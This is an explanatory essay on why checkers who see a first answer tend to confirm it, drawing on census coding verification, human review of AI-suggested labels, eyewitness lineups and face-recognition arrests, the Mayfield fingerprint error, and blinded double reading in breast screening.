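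The rule of thumb implies that better coders should do the first round of coding and weaker ones should check it, but offices usually did the reverse. Lyberg imagines one group of coders who make errors on 20% of items and another who make errors on 10%. If half of all errors survive regardless of who checks, the usual arrangement leaves 10% of items wrong, while having the better group code first leaves only 5% wrong. The Swedish evaluations suggested that the share of errors caught was fairly stable, but managers resisted the idea of switching the roles. By the same arithmetic, a better model may improve the final result more than a better reviewer would, provided that the better model's errors are no harder to notice.

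### The costs of checking and the doubts about majority codes

Dependent verification lasted because it was quick, fairly cheap and easy to fit into the work, though in the 1965 census it still cost more than 20% as much as the coding itself. Lyberg defends the expense on the grounds that people work more carefully when they know someone will check, while acknowledging that some might call it a waste of money.

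Independent verification costs more partly because somebody has to hide the first code from the checker. An office can mask the codes on each form, copy the forms or have coders write on separate sheets. With independent verification, the office may also take longer to notice that a coder's work is getting worse. Cost kept Statistics Sweden from using the method throughout its 1970 census, but by 1986 the method had more or less replaced dependent verification there.

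A majority code can be wrong too. When the three skilled coders in the 1965 evaluation split two to one, the original coder sometimes agreed with the one in the minority. The researchers counted this as an error, though a less serious one. Lyberg thinks this probably made both the coders and the checkers look worse than they were. In the 1970 census, even the experts who supplied the "true" codes often chose a different code when they saw the same item again.

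Independent coders can also make the same mistake. In one example from cause-of-death coding, coders must enter 111 for a certain diagnosis but, under a later instruction, change this to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop reading too early will outvote a third who follows both instructions, and the office will record an error against the careful coder. An American health department tested whether poor coders harmed good coders' records in this way and rejected the hypothesis, although Lyberg thinks it must happen now and then. In one series of tests on occupation coding, a single expert judged the majority code wrong 0.7% to 1.8% of the time, which is still usually much better than dependent verification achieved.

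Copying data from paper avoids this uncertainty because the right answer is on the sheet. In *Check It*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) gave 38 students a spreadsheet of 680 entries that included deliberate errors. Students who compared the screen with the paper by eye left an average of 12.42 errors, while those who retyped everything as a computer flagged mismatches with the first version left an average of 0.47.

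Another group looked at the existing entries while someone read the original values aloud, and left an average of 1.14 errors. These students saw the first answer, as in dependent verification, but they also heard the correct value for every entry. Their result suggests that seeing the first answer does less harm when the checker must consult the source for every entry. However, only seven students used this method, and their error count was not significantly different from that of the students who checked by eye.

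### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied the survey researchers' ideas to AI. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggestion, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the person had to judge correct or incorrect. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors appeared, and experts had already established the right answers.

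The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- whether people who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct value
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Someone who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%.

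People who had to enter a correct value when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than people who only had to click "incorrect". They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and other factors. The extra work would do more damage where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that nobody can save work by approving.

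Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus meaningfully affected how people judged the remaining suggestions. People may already have been trying hard, or the bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Since most of the scored suggestions were wrong, a habit of rejecting suggestions would have raised accuracy in this experiment, but it might lower accuracy when people review a model that is usually right. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

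How often people caught errors depended on the type. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented values, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One table, from BlackBerry, had a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. On these difficult tables, people approved 69% of the wrong suggestions but only 21% approved the correct one, so approval was a sign that a suggestion was wrong. The comparison involves very few tables, but a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge can go wrong in a consistent direction.

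Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot separate the errors people missed because they saw the AI's answer from those they would have made anyway.

### Agreement among people who saw the same suggestion

Labeling projects often judge the quality of their labels by how often annotators, the people who apply the labels, agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement rates can overestimate quality when the annotators all started from the same suggestion, because a wrong suggestion can lead several of them to the same wrong answer.

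Suppose a model labels 80% of items correctly and two annotators review its labels separately. Each annotator keeps every right label, keeps half of the wrong ones, and corrects the rest, so each ends up right on 90% of items. They agree on every item the model got right. On the other 20%, they both correct the label a quarter of the time and both keep it a quarter of the time. They therefore agree on 90% of items, and one in 18 of the labels they agree on is wrong.

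Now suppose two other annotators see no suggestions. They are also right on 90% of items, their mistakes are unrelated, and there are many possible labels. They agree on only about 81% of items, but almost all the labels they agree on are right. A manager who judged annotators by how often they agree would prefer the first pair, although both pairs are equally accurate and the second pair's agreement is better evidence that a label is right.

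### Labels suggested by language models

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include a group that worked without AI suggestions. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five annotators read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as a plain list of tags, a list that named AI as its source, or answers already highlighted on the screen.

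Without suggestions, a majority of annotators agreed on 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they agreed on 81% to 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators chose the same label as GPT-4 in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The model also appeared more accurate when annotators had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of test. The suggestions could also have changed a study's conclusions. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which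 people based their decisions about vaccination on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

The unassisted labels can't be treated as ground truth, however, because the themes required interpretation and people working alone often disagreed. Some suggestions may have reminded annotators of themes they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what texts reveal about their speakers and saw the model's answers only after giving their own. When they applied a label they were usually right, but for most labels they missed many of the texts it fitted, often around half. The model found some of the missing cases, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian. These figures come from texts chosen largely because of disagreements, so they probably overstate how much people miss in general. They still suggest that some of the extra agreement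 in the vaccination study could have come from improved labels.

In other tasks, suggestions have saved time without an obvious loss of quality. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) studied people who mark errors in a translation and then score it. When software marked likely errors in advance, the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the quality of the annotations stayed the same. The study also found little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. The software, designed to find as many errors as possible, showed people where to look, but they still chose the score themselves.

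Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, found that reviewers were faster and more accurate when they started from a model's answers. Three doctors and a medical student extracted facts, such as the date of diagnosis or a family history of cancer, from the records of patients with bowel disease. Each handled ten patients by hand and ten by correcting values a language model had filled in. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the model, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

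A typical patient in that study had more than 270 notes, so someone searching by hand could easily miss a fact. The model's answers linked to supporting passages, so checking an answer was much easier than finding one. The New York annotators had no such passage to settle whether a theme applied. However, the clinical study was small, and one clinician supplied all the reference answers. The reviewers also could not see facts the model had missed, so their approval was not evidence that the record was complete. The gain in accuracy also does not show how many of the model's errors they caught.

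Suggestions do not always save time, though that is a common reason for showing them. The New York annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. Because both had seen the model's labels, that agreement may overstate how accurate the labels were. The team then asked them to label texts without seeing the model's answers, but went back to having them check the model's labels for another 160 texts.

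### Why the first answer survives

Lyberg and colleagues proposed four psychological reasons why checkers leave errors in place, and Beck and colleagues adapted them to AI. People try to save mental effort, and they rely on shortcuts instead of examining each case. They let trust in a source, or liking for it, override their reasoning. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they look for a reason behind a strange answer that may simply be a mistake.

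Keeping an answer usually takes less effort than replacing it. The emissions experiment supports this, because people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to find another number for each one they rejected. The New York experiment is also consistent with this, since unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when its labels were already highlighted.

But saving effort cannot explain the whole effect. The New York annotators who saw a plain list of tags still had to select every label themselves, yet they chose far more of GPT-4's labels than people working alone did. They did not finish faster or fail simple checks of their understanding more often. Schroeder and colleagues attribute much of the effect to anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it, especially if it is plausible. A person can read the excerpt carefully and still interpret it in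 light of the suggested theme, so telling reviewers to slow down may not restore the judgement they would have made alone. Some of the effect may also have been sensible learning from the model, which the experiment could not distinguish from anchoring.

People may also stop looking for errors once a result seems right. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read positive results from six real trials of a teaching method, and most predicted a similar benefit in an imaginary new trial. They then analysed data from the new trial for two states, one after the other. In the data file, 99 marked a missing test score, as stated in the accompanying notes. Applicants who mistook 99 for a real score found a clear benefit in one state and clear harm in the other, while those who removed the missing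 scores found almost no effect in either. The researchers randomly assigned which false result each applicant would see first.

The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown they could use the required statistical method. In the first state, 7.8% of those whose error would first produce the expected benefit spotted it, compared with 8.8% of those whose error would first produce the surprising harm. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and chance could easily explain so small a difference. They later added evidence from the second state, where some applicants noticed the error for the first time. With both states combined, a surprising result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or 18%. The two-sided p-value was about 0.05, so the evidence for the effect is suggestive but not strong.

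More than nine in ten applicants missed the error in the first state whichever result it produced, so a surprising result helped only a few of them notice it. The applicants were checking their own work, and reviewers of someone else's may behave differently. If reviewers react the same way, they will be most likely to miss a model's error when the result matches what they expected. Applicants with better coding scores spotted the error more often overall, but the estimated effect of a surprising result was no smaller for them, so skill did not seem to protect against this bias.

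## When does an eyewitness confirm a suspect independently?

Census checkers and annotators of AI labels can often see the first answer while they work. In a lineup, the police don't tell the witness whom they suspect, because they want to know whether the witness will pick the same person from memory. The likelihood ratio of a pick is the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent suspects.

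### The lineup as a test

A lineup contains one suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or say that the culprit is not there. If the witness picks a filler, the police can recognize the mistake and nobody is put at risk. It is also a sign that the witness's memory is poor or that the suspect may be the wrong person. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, cites data on nearly 17,000 real witnesses in which nearly 40% of all picks were of fillers.

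Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, compare a lineup to an experiment. The police's hypothesis is that the suspect is guilty, and a good lineup gives the witness a fair chance to contradict it. They set out five rules for lineups, which Wells and other psychologists had recommended in 1998.

| Rule | What it protects against |
|---|---|
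| One suspect, with at least five fillers | A witness who guesses will always land on a suspect |
| Fillers who fit what the police know of the culprit's looks | The witness picks the suspect because nobody else fits |
| A warning that the culprit may not be there | The witness feels obliged to pick the closest face |
| An administrator who does not know which person is the suspect | The administrator gives hints, often without meaning to |
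| A record of the witness's confidence, made at once | Later events change how sure the witness feels |

In a lineup of six photographs where the suspect doesn't stand out, a witness who guesses has a one in six chance of picking an innocent suspect. Fillers, the photographs of people who aren't suspects, don't provide this protection if they look nothing like the culprit, and they can also make witnesses more confident in a wrong pick. Researchers test for this by giving the witness's description to people who never saw the crime. If those people can tell which photograph shows the suspect, the fillers don't adequately protect an innocent suspect.

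Warning witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup has a large effect. Kovera describes a 1981 experiment in which Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism during a lecture and later asked 100 of the students to identify the vandal. When he was absent from the lineup, 78% of the students whose instructions implied that he was there picked somebody, compared with 33% of those who were told he might not be. A 1997 meta-analysis of 22 studies found that leaving out the warning reduced accuracy from 60% to 35% when the culprit was absent. But an officer can weaken the warning in advance by leading witnesses to expect the culprit. When Quinlivan and colleagues did this before the formal instructions, the warning lost most of its effect.

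### Administrators who know the answer

Greathouse and Kovera (2009) tested what happens when the lineup administrator knows who the suspect is. They also varied whether the culprit was present, whether the instructions included the warning, and whether witnesses saw the photographs together or one at a time. When witnesses saw the photographs together and had no warning, they picked the suspect more often if the administrator knew who it was. The extra picks seemed to come from witnesses who would otherwise have chosen a filler. Overall, the likelihood ratio for a suspect pick was twice as high when the administrator did not know who the suspect was.

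Neither the witnesses nor the administrators noticed more pressure when the administrator knew which person was the suspect, so asking them afterwards would not have revealed the problem. A 2017 meta-analysis by Kovera and Evelo found that witnesses pick the suspect more often when the administrator knows who it is, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The influence can be as slight as the administrator leaning forward when the witness looks at the suspect's photograph.

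Police influence on a witness can also be blatant. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes a security guard near St. Louis who remembered little about the men who had attacked him. He looked at six photographs, set aside the police's suspect, Christopher Gatlin, and chose another man. The detective told him to think about the attackers' features and to cover the tops of the photographs to imagine a hat. The guard then picked Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!" and had him sign the photograph.

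Lineup administrators can also distort the record. Wixted and Wells describe an experiment in which administrators who did not know which person was the suspect recorded every pick, while those who did know often failed to record picks of fillers. If police forces do the same, their files will contain the picks that agree with the police but few of those that disagree. Anyone who used those files to estimate how strongly a pick indicates guilt would overestimate it.

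### Feedback after the choice

After a witness picks someone, a remark from the police can change how sure the witness remembers being at the time. Wells and Bradfield (1998) showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 people picked someone, so all were wrong. The researchers then told some that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was a different person, and told the rest nothing.

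Everyone then answered questions about how certain they had been when they made their choice. The people who had been told they were right remembered being more certain, and having a better view of the gunman, than the others did. The remark affected those who denied its influence as much as those who admitted it.

According to a 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, feedback that confirms a mistaken witness's choice raises the witness's confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, the average mistaken witness who hears such feedback would be more confident than about 84% of those who don't. The feedback has less effect on witnesses who chose correctly, so it also makes right and wrong witnesses harder to tell apart by their confidence.

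An American case from the 1980s followed this pattern. Jennifer Thompson hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton, saying "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and she confidently identified Cotton at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first saw his photograph.

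Feedback might affect reviewers of AI in a similar way. If they are asked how sure they are only after learning that the model gave the same answer, their stated confidence may partly reflect the model's answer.

### When confidence is informative

Cases like Cotton's have led some American courts to tell jurors to give little weight to a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells think this goes too far. They reviewed laboratory experiments and police field studies and concluded that confidence is a reliable sign of accuracy under what they call "pristine" conditions, when the lineup is the first test of the witness's memory and follows all five rules.

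One explanation is that a witness at a first, fair test has little to rely on except how well each face matches memory. Usually only the culprit's face matches strongly, because that face created the memory. In a simple mathematical model of this process, simulated witnesses pick the culprit with high confidence 37% of the time when the culprit is present, and make a high-confidence mistake 2% of the time when the culprit is absent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18.5. For low-confidence picks, the rates are 13% and 9%, and the ratio is only about 1.4.

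After the first test, the witness's confidence comes partly from things other than memory of the crime. A witness who has seen the suspect in a photo lineup, at a hearing and then in court will find the face familiar partly because of those viewings, and that familiarity feels the same as a memory of the crime.

Even a confident first pick can mislead if the police rarely put the culprit in the lineup. At a likelihood ratio of 18.5, a pick raises a 50% chance of guilt to 95%, but it raises a 10% chance only to 67%. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend that police have some objective evidence against a person before showing that person to a witness.

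Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, agree that an unsure first pick is a warning sign and that confidence in the courtroom is worth little. They dispute how far to trust a confident first pick in a real case. Part of the disagreement concerns people who were convicted and later cleared by DNA tests. Wixted and Wells, citing a book by Brandon Garrett, wrote that most of those misidentified by witnesses were at first identified with low confidence.

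Garrett, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, rejects that reading of his evidence. He obtained records of 161 trials. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 64 they had first picked someone else or nobody. For most of the others, no evidence of the witness's first reaction survives, because police in the 1980s and 1990s seldom wrote it down. The whole identification procedure was recorded in only four cases. The records therefore cannot show how often witnesses were both confident and wrong at the first test.

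Berkowitz and colleagues also list witnesses whose confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, and confidence is less informative in witnesses aged 40 or more. In one study, people with a poor memory for faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. The first official test is also not really the first if the witness has already seen the suspect's face in a newspaper or on Facebook.

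Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) objected that evidence that confidence is informative when police follow all the rules does not show that it is uninformative when they break one. Later research has not settled how much the conditions matter. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, which draws on a laboratory experiment and on lineups run by police in Houston, found that poor viewing conditions did little to reduce the accuracy of highly confident picks, although witnesses made far fewer of them. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes the findings on adults since 2017 as mixed.

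### When software finds the suspect

Lineup fillers protect an innocent suspect only if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. Face-recognition software reduces an image of the culprit's face to a set of measurements, compares them with those of photographs in a database, and lists the most similar people. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is an innocent person who resembles the culprit.

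Wixted and Wells anticipated this problem in 2017, as police gained access to more surveillance images. They had found no DNA exoneration in which a purely coincidental resemblance misled a witness, but they knew of cases in which police had searched for someone who looked like the culprit. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police found him using a sketch based on the victim's memory. He closely resembled both the sketch and the real attacker, and the victim picked him.

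The search selects a face because it resembles the culprit, and the witness then judges it by the same criterion. The suspect has therefore already passed a version of the witness's test, even if the witness knows nothing about the search and has never spoken to the detective.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose police find a suspect through other evidence, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent, 36% of witnesses pick someone, and those picks are spread evenly over six photographs, so 6% pick the suspect. A pick of the suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 (60% divided by 6%).

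Now suppose police find the suspect with a face search and choose the fillers in the usual way. Witnesses still pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. But an innocent suspect looks much more like the culprit than any filler does, and 40% of witnesses pick that person. The ratio falls to 1.5. The search may also leave more doubt about the suspect before the lineup, so the table uses a 20% starting chance of guilt instead of 50%.

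| Illustrative figures | Found by other evidence | Found by resemblance, ordinary fillers | Found by resemblance, equally similar fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a guilty suspect | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Witness picks an innocent suspect | 6% | 40% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Chance of guilt before the lineup | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of guilt after a pick | 91% | 27% | 56% |

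The last column shows the remedy that Wixted and Wells propose. If police found the suspect because he resembled an image, they should choose fillers who resemble the same image, so that an innocent suspect no longer stands out. Some witnesses may miss a guilty suspect in this harder test, and more may pick someone when the culprit is absent, but a pick of the suspect regains much of its value as evidence. The remedy doesn't raise the low chance of guilt before the lineup, and only other evidence can.

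How far the ratio falls depends on what the witness remembers. Someone who spent time with the culprit might notice a difference that a blurred image doesn't show, which is an advantage over someone who has seen only the image.

### Who identified Williams, Parks and Woodruff

American police have arrested several people after a facial recognition search and a mistaken identification. Accounts of these arrests often say that an eyewitness confirmed the match, but court papers from three of the cases describe very different kinds of witness.

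In 2018, someone stole about $3,800 worth of goods from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a still from the shop's video for a face search, which matched it to Robert Williams's expired driving licence. According to Kovera, whose report Williams's side commissioned for his lawsuit, nobody who saw the theft identified him. A security worker who had only watched the video picked his photograph after a detective told her that face recognition had found a suspect. That detective, who knew which photograph showed Williams, stayed in the room while another officer ran the lineup. The security worker compared the six photographs with a still from the video and took seven minutes to choose.

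The security worker repeated the software's task with the same video, knowing that the software had found someone. The task is also hard. In one experiment that Kovera cites, people compared a person standing in front of them with ten photographs. When none of the photographs showed that person, 38% picked one anyway.

The officer who confirmed the match to Nijeer Parks had met the culprit. A man suspected of shoplifting at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave the police a fake Tennessee driving licence and escaped. An investigator in another police force ran the licence photograph through a face search, which suggested Parks. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Parks's lawsuit, reconstructs what happened next from the officers' testimony.

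Sergeant Tapia, who had not been at the hotel, compared the two photographs and told the court they showed "the same person". Officer Lyszyk, who had been there, learned that face recognition had produced a match and then saw a photograph of Parks with no fillers. He said he thought Parks looked like the suspect. This was probably the confirmation that Inquest attributes to an eyewitness. Lyszyk also wrote in his warrant application that the hotel manager had named Parks as the suspect, but he later admitted the manager did not know who Parks was. Parks spent ten days in jail and nearly ten months under prosecution.

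In the lawsuit, the police argued that Lyszyk's identification strengthened their grounds for arrest, although neither officer had mentioned it when applying for the warrants. Lyszyk could draw on his own memory, but he was shown only one photograph and told of a match. He therefore could not pick a filler by mistake, and he had a strong reason to expect that the photograph showed the right man.

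Porcha Woodruff's case came closest to a proper lineup. In January 2023, a man in Detroit spent several hours with a woman he did not know before an armed man stole his car. Police ran a face search on an image of a woman from a petrol station's video. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates. An analyst chose Woodruff, a second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the first analyst had eliminated the other 72.

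The victim then looked at six photographs and picked Woodruff, saying he had spent hours with the woman. A detective other than the lead investigator had prepared the lineup, using a 2015 mugshot instead of the photograph the face search had found. But the lead investigator was present and asked the victim whether he was sure. There is no sign in the court's account that the victim knew about the face search.

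Police arrested Woodruff two weeks later. The lead investigator realised as soon as she saw Woodruff that they had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Police already had another lead before the lineup. A man they had arrested in the stolen car had looked at an image of the woman and said she was a Facebook friend called Trinidad.

These arrests are known because they were mistakes, so they cannot show how often witnesses are right when they confirm a face search result. But they show that three confirmations described similarly in a police file can differ greatly in value as evidence.

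### The dispute over Woodruff's lineup

Woodruff sued the lead investigator for false arrest. In a separate *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed that December, the ACLU argued that her lineup could not justify the arrest. The search had supplied a woman who looked very like the culprit, and an officer had filled the rest of the lineup by hand with five people who looked less like the culprit. If the culprit was not in the lineup, the witness was likely to pick the lookalike. The database held only Michigan arrest photographs, and nobody knew whether the culprit had ever been arrested there.

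The ACLU relied on research about lineups in general and did not report a test of how much Woodruff stood out in hers. It also pointed out that the victim had been drinking and believed the woman had drugged him. Its claim that witnesses make more mistakes when they see the photographs together, instead of one at a time, is less well supported, because *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* found that witnesses told guilty and innocent suspects apart better when they saw the photographs together.

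The investigator and the city accepted that a face search alone cannot justify an arrest. The investigator argued that the victim's identification provided the additional evidence she needed, and that the law protected her from liability in any case. Her lawyers added that the FBI had trained the analysts to compare faces. But Detroit's police chief had said publicly, after Woodruff sued, that police can "taint the photo lineup" by including the person who looks most like the suspect.

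In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy ruled for the investigator without a trial. She called Woodruff's arrest and detention troubling, but found no evidence that the investigator had knowingly or recklessly misled the official who signed the warrant. She did not decide whether the face search had spoiled the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt the ACLU's argument. She still took the argument seriously and discussed the weaknesses of face searches and human review at length. She added that the investigator would probably have been immune even if the ACLU was right, because no earlier case had given the investigator fair warning. Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that he planned to appeal.

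By then, Detroit had changed its rules. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, the city paid Williams $300,000 to settle his case, and a federal court will oversee the agreement for four years. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must now make sure that independent, reliable evidence other than a face search links the suspect to the crime. Officers also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a lineup. Gary Wells has also said that the two together should not be enough to charge someone.

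In terms of the illustrative table, requiring other evidence raises the chance of guilt before the lineup, but it does not restore the likelihood ratio of the pick, because the suspect still resembles the culprit more than the fillers do. Another of Detroit's new rules may interfere with the remedy Wixted and Wells suggest. It bars fillers who look so much like the suspect that someone who knows the suspect might struggle to tell them apart, and it lists images from face searches as an example. The ACLU presents this rule as a response to suggestive lineups, but it could stop police from using a face search to find fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does.

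### Fingerprint examiners who knew the first conclusion

Fingerprint searches produce lookalikes too. After the March 2004 train bombings in Madrid, Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. A computer search returned 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner matched the print to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner and a supervisor agreed, both knowing that a colleague had already declared a match. Spanish police reported in April that they did not think the prints matched, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May.

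An outside expert appointed by the court also examined the prints, knowing what the FBI had concluded, and agreed. Four people had now endorsed the match, but three of them had known the conclusion they were checking. On the same day that the outside expert agreed, Spanish police announced that they had matched the print to an Algerian man. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one from Madrid. Searching millions of prints for the closest ones makes a close but false match more likely. The inspector general also found that FBI examiners had reasoned backwards, seeing details in the blurred print from Madrid after noticing them in Mayfield's. Some forensic laboratories now ask examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a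 suspect's.

In an experiment published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues used the Mayfield case to test how much expectations affect experts. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in casework years earlier, but said that the prints came from the Mayfield mistake. Three examiners said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion. The group was tiny, but each examiner was judging the same prints as before, so differences in skill or difficulty cannot explain the changes.

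In a larger experiment from 2012, Dror and colleagues studied the ranked lists that computers give to examiners. They inserted 3,680 lists into the normal work of 23 examiners. Each list offered 15 candidates for one crime-scene print. The researchers varied the position of the true match, which affected how often examiners missed it. When examiners declared a false match, they more often chose a candidate near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. Shuffling the candidates would remove the clue in their order, but the computer would still have selected every candidate for its resemblance to the print.

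## Do second readings of medical scans supply a second opinion?

Breast-screening programmes routinely discover their mistakes because doctors usually diagnose a missed cancer later, whereas mistakes like the Mayfield fingerprint match often come to light by accident. In many European programmes, two readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Records from these programmes cover hundreds of thousands of women and show what a second reader adds, and what changes when that reader knows the first reader's decision.

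Programmes differ in how they handle disagreement between readers. English centres send disputed cases to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides. In the Dutch region that supplied much of the evidence below, patients were recalled if either reader recommended it.

### What a second reader adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither radiologist knew the other's verdict. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

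The study also traced 162 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. With these included, the first readers caught 71% of all the cancers and missed about 250. The second readers came from the same team of 13 radiologists, so they were probably about as good. If the two readers' misses had been independent, the second readers would have caught about 71% of those 250, but they caught only 33%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because some interval cancers are invisible on the scan or start growing after it. The rest suggests that both readers found the same cancers hard to see.

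When the first reader had passed a scan, the second reader also passed it for 99.4% of the women without cancer and 67% of the women with cancer, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A disagreement was much more informative, because the second reader was about 59 times as likely to recall a woman with cancer as a woman without it. Many of the extra cancers the second reader found were slow-growing types, some of which might never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would read after them.

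### Hiding the first verdict

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, tested whether the second reader should know what the first had decided. Over two years and 87,487 screenings, one Dutch region alternated each month between hiding the first reader's decision from the second and showing it.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues later compared the two methods among 1.1 million women in England (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021). The readers used software that could hide the first reader's verdict by showing only "Entered". The table gives the results of both studies per 1,000 women screened.

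| Per 1,000 women | Netherlands, verdict hidden | Netherlands, verdict shown | England, verdict hidden | England, verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 33 | 28 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled without cancer | 26 | 22 | 30.8 | 33.0 |

In the Netherlands, hiding the verdict raised the programme's sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, from 76% to 83%. It also led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women, mostly of women without cancer. The difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity, which also counts interval cancers, is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.01).

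Either Dutch reader alone could have a patient recalled, so the second reader could change the outcome only when the first had cleared the scan. The lower sensitivity therefore suggests that some second readers cleared a scan because the first reader had. First readers may also have worked differently in the months when the second reader would see their verdict.

English second readers seem to have copied recalls instead. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the first reader's verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall the woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not the verdict was visible. Neither study observed how readers used the verdict, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

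In England, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall does harm because two recalls usually send a woman straight for tests. If the second reader had disagreed, arbitrators would have looked at the scan and might have spared her the tests. This would explain why English centres recalled fewer women when they hid the first reader's verdict from the second, yet found about as many cancers.

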